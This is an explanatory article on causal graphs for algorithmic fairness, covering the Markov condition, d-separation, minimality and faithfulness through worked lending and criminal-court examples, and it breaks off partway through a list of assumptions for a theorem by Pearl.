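# Causal graphs for fairness: the Markov condition, minimality and direct causal influence

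## How a causal graph represents a classifier

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the method to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people unequally, now use causal graphs to describe classifiers. A classifier is any procedure that uses information about a person to sort them into one of a few categories, such as approve or refuse. Most classifiers in this literature are computer programs, but the same kind of graph can represent hiring committees and criminal courts, which do much the same job.

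*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes the causal approach as asking whether a protected attribute has a causal effect on a decision, instead of whether the decision discriminates with respect to that attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, on which unequal treatment is restricted or morally suspect. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), this causal notion of discrimination was popularised by audit studies, in which researchers send employers near-identical applications under names that suggest different races. However, establishing a causal effect generally takes an experiment that manipulates the attribute, and nobody can randomly assign a race or a religion to loan applicants. Without such an experiment, researchers can still use a causal graph to state their assumptions about the causes.

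### The output and the outcome

Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, use four symbols common in the field. A is the protected attribute, and X is the set of features, the other information about a person. Y is the true outcome the classifier tries to predict, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the classifier's output. For a bank, A might be an applicant's ethnic group, X the applicant's income and existing debt, Y whether the applicant would repay a loan, and Ŷ the bank's prediction about repayment. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and set Ŷ to 1 when the score exceeds a threshold.

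Y and Ŷ need separate nodes in the graph because they have different causes. Whether someone repays depends on wages, illness and luck, while the prediction depends on the inputs to the bank's formula. An arrow from a variable into Y means that the variable directly affects repayment, which can be true whether or not it also has an arrow into Ŷ, and the classifier can likewise use a variable that has no direct effect on repayment.

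Researchers also need both variables to talk about errors. COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, became the best-known case after journalists at ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, against 28% of Black defendants. Each figure compares Ŷ with Y inside one racial group. (The records hold only a stand-in for Y, since they count arrests or convictions and miss crimes that nobody detected.)

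A classifier's error rates can be equal across groups even when Y itself reflects discrimination. Suppose Y is a college's past admission decision, and the college rejected women it would have admitted had they been men. A classifier that reproduced those decisions perfectly would have an error rate of zero for both sexes, and it would repeat the discrimination. Chiappa and Isaac make this point about perfect models in general.

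### Reading the graph

In the bank example, if discrimination in the labour market lowers the incomes of one ethnic group, the graph has an arrow from A to income. The bank's software uses income and existing debt, both of which also affect repayment, so the graph has arrows from each of them to both Y and Ŷ.

This is a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG), which means that every link is an arrow and no route along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Income and debt are the *parents* of Ŷ because each has an arrow into it. Income, Y and Ŷ are *descendants* of A because the arrows lead from A to each of them, directly or through other variables. Debt is not a descendant of A, so the graph implies that ethnic group has no effect on debt. Some definitions, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also count every variable as a descendant of itself, which avoids exceptions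 later.

A *path* is a chain of links between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If all the arrows point forward, as in A → income → Ŷ, the path is *directed*, and influence can travel along it. On the path income → Ŷ ← debt, both arrows point into Ŷ, so Ŷ is a *collider* on that path.

Colliders matter because selecting people by the value of a collider can make unrelated variables correlated. Suppose that income and debt are unrelated among all applicants. Among approved applicants they will probably be related, since someone with a low income was most likely approved because they had little debt. An analyst who studied only the bank's customers might conclude that low earners avoid borrowing, when the pattern comes from the bank's approval rule.

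Chiappa and Isaac use a collider to show how an attribute can influence Ŷ without influencing Y at all. In their example, students on a music degree take one test at the start and another at the end. Aptitude M, which nobody observes, raises both scores. The examiners of the first test mark women down, so sex A also affects the first score X, but it does not affect the final score Y. The graph is A → X ← M → Y, with X as a collider. In numbers, let X = αA + βM and Y = γM, where A and M are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. The best linear prediction of Y from X alone is

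Ŷ = [γβ / (α² + β²)] · (αA + βM).

The term αA is the examiners' bias. It enters the prediction even though Y does not contain it and the classifier was not given the student's sex. Adding sex as an input removes the bias in this case, because the best prediction becomes (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which simplifies to γM. This fix depends on the linear set-up, and Chiappa and Isaac warn that it may fail elsewhere.

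Independence and conditional independence connect graphs with probabilities. Two variables are *independent* if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if this holds once the value of the third is known. In symbols, B and C are independent given D when P(B | C, D) = P(B | D). Philosophers call this D "screening off" C from B.

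A lending example with invented figures shows the difference. A bank's classifier uses income as its only feature, and approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of those with low incomes, whatever their ethnic group. In one group 60% of applicants have high incomes, and in the other 40% do. The approval rates are then 60% and 50%, so approval depends on ethnic group. Among applicants with the same income, both groups have the same approval rate, so approval is independent of ethnic group given income.

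An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Setting a variable A to the value a is written do(A=a). In the graph, this deletes every arrow into A and leaves the other arrows unchanged. In a randomised drug trial, for example, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and insurance, which would normally affect who takes it, no longer do.

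Intervening on a variable can give a very different answer from observing it. Chiappa and Isaac describe an employer who hires on the basis of education, in a society where education also influences religious belief. The graph is religion ← education → hiring. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that the employer hires 50% of graduates and 20% of other applicants. Half the applicants are religious; 40% of these are graduates, compared with 70% of the non-religious. The employer then hires 32% of religious applicants and 41% of non-religious ones. Now imagine setting everyone's religion from outside. Education stays as it was, with 55% graduates overall, and the hiring rate is 36.5% whichever religion one sets:

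P(hired | do(religion)) = 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.365.

The nine-point gap in the records is real, but religion does not cause it. Education is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate when neither affects the other, or distorts the apparent size of the effect when one does.

### Three graphs of a criminal trial

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, apply this vocabulary to criminal courts. They treat a trial as a classifier whose inner workings are hidden and whose output Ŷ is a conviction or an acquittal. Y is whether the defendant committed the crime. Three of their graphs leave Y out and focus on how a group characteristic might affect the verdict.

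In one example, the court uses a defendant's age as evidence of guilt because young people commit more violent crime, so an arrow runs from age to the verdict. Religion correlates with age in the local population, but no arrow runs from religion to age or to the verdict. The missing arrows imply that if a young Muslim defendant had belonged to another religion, the defendant would have been just as young and the court would have reached the same verdict. Some common cause, such as migration, may explain the correlation. A complete graph would have to show it, either as a further variable with arrows into both religion and age or as a double-headed arrow between the two, the standard sign for a common cause that the graph omits.

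Another graph describes a court that treats low household income and childhood exposure to violence as supporting evidence. Arrows run from minority status to both features, and from both features to the verdict. The arrows from minority status represent discrimination in hiring, segregation, and a lack of investment in poor neighbourhoods. The absence of an arrow directly from minority status to the verdict means that the court treats two defendants alike if they have the same income and the same exposure to violence. Minority status still influences the verdict indirectly. If a wrongly convicted minority defendant had belonged to the majority, they would have been more likely to grow up in a richer household and so less likely to be convicted.

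The remaining graph has an arrow directly from group membership to the verdict. It could equally represent a court with an explicit rule about race or a jury whose members are biased without realising it. The arrow means that group membership has an effect on the verdict that does not pass through any other variable shown, whether or not anyone intended this.

### Why error rates do not settle the matter

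Comparing how often the court wrongly convicts innocent members of each group cannot replace the graphs, as an example from Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023) shows. Di Bello and colleagues adapt the example to criminal trials. In their version, the same court system applies the same age-based rule in two counties. Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in one county and older in the other, because patterns of migration, urbanisation and employment differ.

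Suppose the system wrongly convicts 10% of innocent young defendants and 2% of innocent older ones, regardless of religion.

| | Share of innocent defendants who are young | False conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| County 1, Christians | 75% | 8% |
| County 1, Muslims | 25% | 4% |
| County 2, Christians | 25% | 4% |
| County 2, Muslims | 75% | 8% |

Going by error rates, the system is biased against Christians in the first county and against Muslims in the second. Yet the rule is identical in both places and takes no account of religion. Only the age structure of the population has changed. (The rule may still be unfair to the young, as Di Bello and colleagues point out, but that is a different complaint.)

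The comparison can also fail in the opposite direction, with equal rates despite a plain bias. Di Bello and colleagues imagine a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones, and prosecutors who bring weak cases against Black people but only stronger cases against white people. Suppose the jury convicts white defendants only on strong evidence, but Black defendants on moderate evidence as well. One in five innocent white defendants faces strong evidence and is convicted, while the rest face moderate evidence and are acquitted. Four in five innocent Black defendants face only weak evidence, so the jury acquits them and convicts the rest. The false conviction rate is 20% in both groups, although race directly influences the verdict.

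A natural remedy is to compare people who are alike in other respects, but this cannot always show whether group membership influences the verdict. The comparison works in Beigang's example, where young Christians and young Muslims have the same false conviction rate, as do older Christians and older Muslims. Beigang's doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), develops a remedy of this general kind, using a technique called matching to modify the usual error-rate criteria. In the court that relies on income and exposure, however, comparing people with the same levels of both would also show no gap, even though minority status does influence the verdict there. In both courts, group membership correlates with features that affect the verdict and makes no further difference to the verdict rates once those features are known, so the records could look the same. The graphs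 differ over what would happen if a person's group were different, which a table of frequencies does not show.

Reading an arrow as a cause needs justification, which Di Bello and colleagues address in a footnote. They treat their arrows as relations of direct causal influence, and say this requires two conditions: the Markov condition, which ties the arrows to facts about conditional independence, and minimality, which rules out redundant arrows. The footnote gives each condition one sentence, and the paper then moves on to fairness. Every later judgement about whether race or religion influences a verdict relies on the arrows being right, so it matters exactly what the two conditions demand and how anyone could know that they hold for a real classifier.

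## What the Markov condition requires

The Markov condition holds when each variable in a causal graph is independent of its other non-descendants, given its parents. Once one knows a variable's direct causes, only its own effects can help to predict it further. A causal graph together with probabilities that satisfy the condition is a *causal Bayesian network*.

This version of the condition is called screening off, because a variable's parents screen it off from the rest of the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives two others, a formula for multiplying probabilities and a test on the paths of the graph. All three are equivalent for a DAG, but they are useful for different purposes.

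### Checking a simple graph

Take a bank that lends to two ethnic groups, A=0 and A=1, and let X=1 mean that an applicant has a steady job. In this invented example, 80% of the first group have steady jobs and 40% of the second. The bank approves 70% of applicants with steady jobs and 30% of those without. (These rates are not 100% and 0% because the bank's software also uses other features, which are unrelated to ethnic group and to employment.) The approval rates for the two groups are

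P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46.

The groups differ by 16 percentage points, but the gap disappears among applicants with the same employment status. A and Ŷ are therefore dependent, but independent given X.

The natural graph is A → X → Ŷ. Ŷ has X as its only parent and A as its only other non-descendant, so Ŷ must be independent of A given X, which it is. The condition imposes no constraint on X or A, because X has no non-descendants other than its parent A, and both other variables are descendants of A. The graph therefore satisfies the condition, but it would have failed if the bank had approved, say, 75% of steady workers in one group and 65% in the other.

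If we add an arrow from A to Ŷ, the graph shows ethnic group directly influencing the decision. Ŷ then has two parents, A and X, and no other non-descendants. The Markov condition therefore requires no independence, so the graph satisfies it with these figures or any others.

The same approval records therefore fit both a graph in which the bank treats ethnic group as relevant and a graph in which it does not. This is because the Markov condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, specifies only when variables must be independent, never when they must be dependent. Data can count against a graph that is missing an arrow or a common cause, but the Markov condition alone never proves that an arrow is present. Minimality is needed to remove the surplus arrow.

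### Factorisation

The second version of the condition concerns the joint distribution, which is the table of probabilities for every combination of values. According to this version, one can compute the whole table by multiplying together the probability of each variable given its parents. For the bank,

P(A, X, Ŷ) = P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Ŷ | X).

If half of all applicants belong to each group, the share who belong to the second group, lack a steady job and get a loan is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. All eight combinations can be calculated from five numbers, namely the size of one group, two employment rates and two approval rates. A table with no restrictions needs seven. Adding the arrow from A to Ŷ also brings the count to seven, because the bank could then have a different approval rate for each combination of group and employment, so the larger graph places no restrictions on the table.

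Factorisation follows from screening off. The rules of probability guarantee, whatever the causes are, that

P(A, X, Ŷ) = P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Ŷ | A, X).

Since X screens Ŷ off from A, one can drop A from the last factor. The same method works for any DAG. One lists the variables so that every parent comes before its children, writes down the probability of each variable given everything earlier in the list, and then drops everything except the parents from each condition. The Markov condition allows this because nothing earlier in the list can be a descendant. To recover the independence from the factorisation, one divides the factorised formula by P(A, X), which leaves P(Ŷ | X), an expression that does not contain A.

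This version is the most convenient for working out interventions. Setting X from outside replaces the factor P(X | A) and leaves the other factors unchanged. If A → X → Ŷ is the true causal graph and a jobs programme gave every applicant steady work, the bank would approve 70% of both groups.

### d-separation

Larger graphs imply independences that are hard to spot from the parents alone. The third version of the condition uses a test called *d-separation* (the d stands for "directional"), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. The analyst checks whether the variables held fixed block every path between two other variables. Whether they block a path depends on how the arrows meet along it.

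In a *chain*, such as A → X → Ŷ, the arrows all point the same way. The path is open when X isn't held fixed, so ethnic group (A) can predict approval (Ŷ). Holding job status (X) fixed blocks the path, so among people with steady jobs, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict approval.

In a *fork*, two arrows leave the same variable, as in religion ← education → hiring, the graph of the employer who hires on education. In this graph, religion predicts hiring overall, but not among graduates alone. Holding the middle variable fixed blocks a fork just as it blocks a chain, so one cannot tell the two apart from probabilities alone.

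A *collider* does the opposite and blocks the path until someone holds it fixed. Di Bello and colleagues describe biased prosecutors who charge Black suspects on weaker evidence, which produces the path race → charge ← evidence. To add some figures, suppose that half the suspects of each race face strong evidence. Prosecutors charge all of these, along with half of the Black suspects who face weak evidence and none of the white ones. Race and strength of evidence are unrelated among suspects, but among defendants, all the white people face strong evidence and only two thirds of the Black people do. Holding a descendant of the collider fixed can also open the path. For example, a researcher who studies only cases that ended in a verdict unintentionally selects people who were charged, since nobody receives a verdict without a charge.

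A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z. Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. If Z d-separates two variables, the Markov condition requires them to be independent given Z.

One can use the rule to decide which variables are worth holding fixed. Imagine that parents' wealth affects where a child lives, that the neighbourhood affects both the child's school and the chance of an arrest, and that the school affects later income:

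wealth → neighbourhood → school → income, with a further arrow neighbourhood → arrest.

Income and arrest are correlated. Parents' wealth is a common cause of both, but holding it fixed need not remove the correlation, because children of equally rich parents can grow up in different neighbourhoods. Holding either the neighbourhood or the school fixed does remove it, although the school is not a cause of arrests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a graph of this shape to correct the common idea that any variable that screens off a correlation is a common cause of the correlated variables.

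Screening off by parents is a special case of d-separation, because a variable's parents block every path from it to any variable that is neither its parent nor its descendant. If the path's first step goes back to a parent, that parent has an arrow leading out along the path, so it is not a collider, and holding it fixed blocks the path. If the first step goes forward to a child, the arrows must reverse somewhere, because the path ends at a non-descendant. The first reversal occurs at a collider that is a descendant of the starting variable. Neither this collider nor any of its descendants can be a parent of the starting variable, since that would create a cycle, so holding the parents fixed leaves the path blocked.

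### Testing the religion-and-age graph

In the graph that Di Bello and colleagues describe for the age-based court, religion and age correlate but no arrow joins them. The graph satisfies the Markov condition only if it includes the common cause of that correlation, such as migration.

In a hypothetical county, half the defendants are newcomers and half are long-standing residents. Christians make up 80% of the newcomers and 20% of the long-standing residents, and everyone else is Muslim. 70% of newcomers are young, compared with 20% of long-standing residents, and within each group religion and age are unrelated. So 60% of Christian defendants are young, compared with 30% of Muslim defendants. If the court convicts 50% of young defendants and 30% of older ones, it convicts 42% of Christians and 36% of Muslims.

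The Markov condition fails if the graph contains only religion, age and verdict, with a single arrow from age to verdict. Religion has no parents and no descendants other than itself, so the condition requires it to be independent of age and verdict, but it is independent of neither. The factorised formula also wrongly treats religion and age as independent. Since 45% of defendants are young and half are Christian, it predicts that 22.5% are young Christians, but the true figure is 30%.

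Adding migration repairs the graph:

religion ← migration → age → verdict.

Religion now makes no difference to age or the verdict once migration is given, and neither religion nor migration makes a difference to the verdict once age is given. Every variable therefore satisfies the Markov condition, and the graph still contains no directed path from religion to the verdict, as Di Bello and colleagues intended.

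Without data on migration, any DAG on the remaining three variables needs an arrow between religion and age to satisfy the Markov condition, even though neither causes the other. An analyst who assumes that the protected attribute comes first will draw religion → age → verdict. This graph satisfies the condition, but it contains a causal path from religion to conviction that does not exist. It implies that changing every defendant's religion from Muslim to Christian would raise the conviction rate from 36% to 42%. In fact, the rate would stay at the county average of 39% whichever religion was set. The court would be wrongly accused of indirect religious discrimination because the migration data were missing.

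### Causal sufficiency

*Causal sufficiency* rules out this kind of mistake. It is the assumption that every common cause of two variables in the graph is itself in the graph. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) points out that this is less demanding than it may sound. A graph can leave out causes that affect only one of its variables, which are too numerous to include. It can also leave out intermediate steps, in which case an arrow that looks direct stands for a longer route.

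Researchers still disagree about how often they can meet the weaker requirement. Papineau reports that epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think choosing variables carefully is often enough, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. Economists who work with statistics fall in between. Researchers cannot run a randomised trial on religion or race, so anyone who draws a graph of a court or a bank is relying on the more optimistic view, at least for the part of the graph that describes society.

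A double-headed arrow can replace a common cause that is known but unmeasured. The religion-and-age graph then becomes religion ↔ age → verdict. The path-blocking test still works if one treats each end of the double-headed arrow as an arrowhead. Age is then a non-collider between religion and the verdict, so the graph correctly implies that religion and the verdict are independent given age. It does not imply that religion and age are independent.

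The other two versions of the condition need more care when the graph omits a common cause. Suppose that education affects income, income affects a bank's loan decision, and wealthy families both pay for education and guarantee loans. If family wealth is missing from the graph, income is the decision's only parent there. But among applicants with the same income, the better educated would get more loans, because more of them have guarantors. Income doesn't screen off education from the decision because the graph omits wealth, which also affects the decision directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore defines the Markov condition for graphs with double-headed arrows by d-separation alone.

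### Reasons to expect the condition to hold

A 1991 theorem by Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma gives one reason why a graph of real causes that includes every common cause should satisfy the Markov condition. If each variable is a fixed function of its parents and an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another, then the probabilities must satisfy the condition. Each error term stands for all the influences on its variable that the graph leaves out.

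We can model the bank example by giving each applicant two random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn independently of each other and of ethnic group. An applicant gets a steady job if the first number is below 0.8 (for A=0) or below 0.4 (for A=1). The bank approves the loan if the second number is below 0.7 (with a steady job) or below 0.3 (without one). These rules reproduce all the figures above. Once employment is fixed, approval depends only on the second number, which is independent of ethnic group, so ethnic group cannot help predict approval.

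The second random number represents the other features the software uses. If one of these were postcode, and postcode varied with ethnic group, this number would no longer be independent of A. The graph A → X → Ŷ would then fail the test, even though the software never receives ethnic group as an input.

Pearl takes large-scale systems to be deterministic, so that chance enters only through what a model omits. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the Markov condition is a sign that a model includes enough variables for the omitted influences to be independent. A researcher can aim to include enough variables, but the view does not guarantee that any particular graph of a court or a bank does so.

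The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat the Markov condition as an empirical claim. They expect it to hold for the true causal graph of any well-chosen set of large-scale variables, which excludes sets whose variables overlap in meaning or are too coarse. Their reasons are that a great many systems seem to satisfy it and that scientists already rely on it when they run randomised trials.

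Randomisation leaves treatment with no parents in the graph. If recovery is not a descendant of treatment, the Markov condition implies that the two are independent. Researchers rely on this implication when they infer from a higher recovery rate among treated patients that the drug works. Someone who rejected the condition even here would need another reason to rule out a correlation without a cause. Researchers who audit employers make the same inference when they attribute a gap in replies to the names on the applications.

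This argument is persuasive, but it covers only variables with no parents. Someone could accept the results of every randomised trial and still doubt that employment status screens off ethnic group from loan approval in a bank's records. To justify that claim, one has to rely on the theorem or on the general track record.

### Causes that work by chance

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that the Markov condition need not hold where causes are indeterministic. In her best-known example, a factory process makes a useful chemical on 80% of the days it runs, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant on exactly the same days. The process causes both, and neither product causes the other. The Markov condition implies that the two are independent on the days when the factory runs, so they should appear together on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of those days, but they appear together on 80%. A hidden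 common cause can't explain the difference, because the example assumes that nothing earlier determines which days will be productive.

Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended the condition for indeterministic systems in papers published in 1999 and 2004 by connecting it with intervention. If the pollutant does not cause the chemical, it should be possible to intervene on the amount of pollutant without changing the chemical. Hausman and Woodward argue that causal relations that one can disrupt separately in this way will satisfy the Markov condition. Cartwright rejects the connection, and it is not obvious in the factory example. A filter on the chimney would remove the pollutant without affecting the chemical, but the two would still appear together on days without the filter.

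Papineau agrees with Cartwright that the argument from independent errors needs determinism, since without it two effects of the same cause could remain correlated even given that cause. For example, experiments in the early 1980s confirmed that measurements on a pair of entangled particles can be correlated in a way that no common cause could screen off. But these correlations appear only under very carefully controlled conditions, because entangled particles normally collide with other matter first, and the results of those collisions are generally independent. Papineau concludes that, for causal inference at everyday scales, the world behaves as if it were deterministic.

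If that is right, indeterminism is a minor worry for graphs of classifiers. Software that computes a score from its inputs is deterministic in any case, unless its designers add random numbers, which they can make independent of everything else. A jury is harder to be sure about, but unrecorded evidence or shared prejudices seem far more likely than quantum chance to make a graph of its verdicts violate the Markov condition.

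### What makes an arrow causal

Papineau's larger aim is to explain why we can infer causes from correlations at all, which Pearl has called "a gift from the gods". His answer is that causation consists in the kind of structure the theorem describes. One quantity causes another if it comes earlier in a system of deterministic laws whose error terms are independent. Two quantities with no causal link depend on separate error terms, so they cannot be correlated.

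The independence of the errors is also what gives the arrows their direction. Papineau uses the example of weight W and anxiety A, which both raise blood pressure H:

H = aW + bA + e,

where e is the error and W and A are independent. Algebra allows one to rearrange this so that weight appears as the effect: W = H/a − (b/a)A − e/a. The rearranged equation is just as true. However, its error term now contains e, which is also part of the variation in blood pressure, so the errors are no longer independent. On Papineau's account, this is why blood pressure is the effect and weight is one of its causes.

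The account also explains some apparent counterexamples. Race and strength of evidence are correlated among defendants, although neither affects the other, because selecting only people whom prosecutors charged makes the errors dependent. Papineau admits that contrived systems of equations can have independent errors and still misrepresent the causes. He thinks stricter requirements on what counts as a law will exclude these systems, and leaves the details to a forthcoming book.

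The statistician Philip Dawid is more sceptical about reading causes off a DAG. In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), he argues that such a graph is, to begin with, only a way of recording conditional independences, and that its arrows need not correspond to anything in the world. In the bank example, the graphs A → X → Ŷ, A ← X → Ŷ and A ← X ← Ŷ all require only that A and Ŷ are independent given X. The approval records therefore fit all three equally well, even though the third graph has the bank's decision causing the applicant's ethnic group.

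Nobody would believe that graph, but we reject it because of what we know about banks and people, which the table of probabilities does not contain. Dawid wants researchers to state such knowledge openly, as assumptions about how a system they have only observed would behave if someone intervened in it. He recommends adding a separate variable to the graph to mark whether a quantity arose naturally or someone set it, so that these assumptions become independences that a reader can inspect. He objects to treating a graph's arrows as causes without further argument just because the graph satisfies the Markov condition, but he does not dispute the condition as a constraint on probabilities.

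## What minimality requires

A causal graph is minimal if it satisfies the Markov condition and deleting any arrow would violate that condition. In the bank example, the Markov condition holds for both A → X → Ŷ (ethnic group, steady employment, approval) and a larger graph with an extra arrow from A to Ŷ. The larger graph is not minimal, because the condition still holds after the extra arrow is deleted.

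### A test for each arrow

Checking the definition directly would mean trying every possible way of deleting arrows. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, prove that a simpler test gives the same answer. If a graph satisfies the Markov condition, it is minimal exactly when every parent makes a difference to the probabilities of its child for some fixed values of the child's other parents. In symbols, if B is a parent of C, and Z stands for C's other parents, then there must be values for which

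P(C=c | B=b, Z=z) ≠ P(C=c | B=b′, Z=z).

To see why, suppose first that B makes no difference to C once Z is fixed. Then P(C | B, Z) equals P(C | Z), and replacing the first with the second in the factorised formula gives the formula for the graph without the arrow from B to C. This smaller graph therefore satisfies the Markov condition, so the original graph was not minimal.

Now suppose that the original graph is not minimal, so we can remove some of its arrows and still satisfy the Markov condition. Putting arrows back never breaks the condition, because adding arrows never makes a graph imply new independences. We can therefore restore all but one of the removed arrows, say the one from B to C. B is no longer a parent of C, and it can't be a descendant of C, since the original graph would then have contained a cycle. The Markov condition therefore requires C to be independent of B given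 Z, so B fails the test.

An arrow stays in the graph if the cause makes a difference to the effect for at least one set of values of the effect's other direct causes. Suppose a bank approves 70% of applicants with steady jobs in each of two ethnic groups, but among applicants without steady jobs it approves 30% of one group and 25% of the other. The arrow from ethnic group to approval stays, even though ethnic group makes no difference for most of the bank's successful applicants.

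A parent can also pass the test without being correlated with its child overall. For example, a training scheme might try to correct imbalances between the sexes by accepting only women who apply for engineering and men who apply for nursing. If each combination of sex and course has the same number of applicants, the scheme accepts half the women, half the men and half the applicants for each course. Neither sex nor course predicts acceptance alone, but together they determine it. Among engineering applicants, sex determines who is accepted, so the arrow from sex to acceptance stays. *Shaking the causal tree* (Martinelli, Soares-Pinto and Rodrigues, 2022) uses this structure, called an "exclusive or", to show that minimality can hold where methods that compare variables two at a time would find no link.

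### Removing the arrow from the bank's graph

The larger graph of the bank has three arrows, and each needs its own comparison.

| Arrow | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A → X | 80% of one group have steady jobs, and 40% of the other | Keep |
| X → Ŷ | Within each group, the bank approves 70% of people with steady jobs and 30% of those without | Keep |
| A → Ŷ | Approval is 70% for both groups with steady jobs, and 30% for both without | Delete |

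The two remaining arrows still pass the minimality test after the deletion, so A → X → Ŷ is minimal. The 16-point gap between the groups' approval rates remains, and in this graph it arises entirely through the indirect path from ethnic group to approval via employment.

This result depends on drawing the arrows in the right direction. Suppose someone put the bank's decision before employment and drew A → Ŷ, A → X and Ŷ → X. This graph implies no independences, so it satisfies the Markov condition. A is now Ŷ's only parent, so the test compares the overall approval rates of 62% and 46%, and the arrow from A to Ŷ passes. The other two arrows also pass. The same records therefore have one minimal graph with a direct arrow from ethnic group to the decision and another without it. To choose between them, a researcher needs a stronger condition or knowledge of which variables come first.

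### Stronger conditions

*Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023) compares eleven conditions that researchers have proposed for ruling out unsuitable graphs, including the Markov condition itself. The table lists the four that matter most here, minimality and three stronger conditions, from weakest to strongest.

| Condition | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Minimality | An arrow that one could delete without breaking the Markov condition |
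| Pearl-minimality | A rival DAG that satisfies the Markov condition and implies all the same independences and more besides |
| Frugality | A rival DAG that satisfies the Markov condition with fewer arrows |
| Faithfulness | Any independence in the distribution that the graph does not imply |

Any graph that satisfies one of these conditions also satisfies those above it in the table. Pearl-minimality guarantees minimality because deleting an arrow preserves every independence the graph implied and adds at least one, between the two variables the arrow joined. A graph with a deletable arrow is therefore not Pearl-minimal. Lam reports, from work by Forster and colleagues, that frugality guarantees Pearl-minimality. This is because an alternative graph that implied strictly more independences would also have fewer arrows.

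Faithfulness guarantees frugality for a similar reason. If a graph satisfies the Markov condition and has no arrow between two variables, those variables must be independent given some set of the others. A faithful graph must also imply that independence, so it can't have an arrow between them either. Therefore, no graph that satisfies the Markov condition has fewer arrows than a faithful graph.

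With the bank's original figures, A → X → Ŷ satisfies all four conditions. A second graph, which puts the decision before employment, is minimal but not Pearl-minimal, because A → X → Ŷ implies an independence that the second graph does not.

Pearl-minimality and frugality differ only in larger graphs. Suppose that ethnic group affects both employment and savings, that both affect approval, and that the effects along the two routes cancel exactly. The true graph has four arrows. One can also draw a five-arrow graph in which ethnic group and approval both point to employment and to savings, and another arrow connects employment and savings. Lam shows that, in a case with this structure, the five-arrow graph is Pearl-minimal, because it implies that ethnic group and approval are independent overall, which the true graph does not. It isn't frugal, since the true graph has fewer arrows.

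Every distribution has at least one minimal graph, one Pearl-minimal graph and one frugal graph. However, Lam points out that some distributions have no faithful graph, and the training scheme is an example. Any two of sex, course and acceptance are independent, so a faithful graph could not have any arrows. But a graph without arrows would imply that acceptance is independent of sex and course taken together, when the two together determine it.

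### When two influences cancel

Suppose the bank now adds 0.16 to the original approval probability of everyone in group A=1, whether or not they have a steady job, and all other figures stay the same.

| | Approved, steady job | Approved, no steady job | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=0 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| A=1 | 86% | 46% | 62% |

The overall rate for the second group is

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = 0.4 × 0.86 + 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.62.

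The groups' rates match because 0.16 is exactly the size of the indirect effect. People in the second group are 40 percentage points less likely to have a steady job, and a steady job raises the chance of approval by 40 points. Employment therefore lowers the group's approval rate by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the bank's adjustment puts it back. (Whether such an adjustment is fair is a separate question.)

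The true graph has the arrows A → X, X → Ŷ and A → Ŷ. It is minimal, since ethnic group makes a difference of 16 points among people with the same employment status, and the other two arrows are still needed, as before. But it is not faithful, because A and Ŷ are independent overall and a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences.

The true graph is not Pearl-minimal either. In the alternative graph A → X ← Ŷ, X is a collider, so the Markov condition requires only that A and Ŷ are independent overall, which they are. This graph therefore satisfies the condition and implies an independence that the true graph does not. It also has two arrows instead of three, so the true graph isn't frugal.

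One could even generate the bank's records by following the rival graph, first approving 62% of applicants at random and then assigning steady jobs. In the first group, about 90% of the approved applicants and 63% of the refused ones would get steady jobs. In the second, 55% of the approved and 15% of the refused would get them. The resulting table would be the same as the real one, apart from rounding.

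An analyst who relied on faithfulness would choose the rival graph and conclude that ethnic group has no influence on the bank's decisions. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, explain that nobody can detect a cancellation of this kind among three variables from the probabilities alone, because the collider graph fits them too. In their example, which dates from 1976, birth control pills might raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is also a cause of thrombosis.

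Di Bello and colleagues describe offsetting biases in a criminal court that produce the same pattern. Among innocent defendants, race and verdict are independent overall but dependent given the strength of the evidence.

An obvious reason to reject A → X ← Ŷ in the bank's case is that the bank's decision would have to cause the applicant's employment status, which was already settled when the bank decided.

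### What time order adds

Judea Pearl proved in 1988 that knowing the order can be enough to identify the whole graph. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theorem, it needs four assumptions:

- The variables have a known order in time, and only earlier variables can cause later ones.
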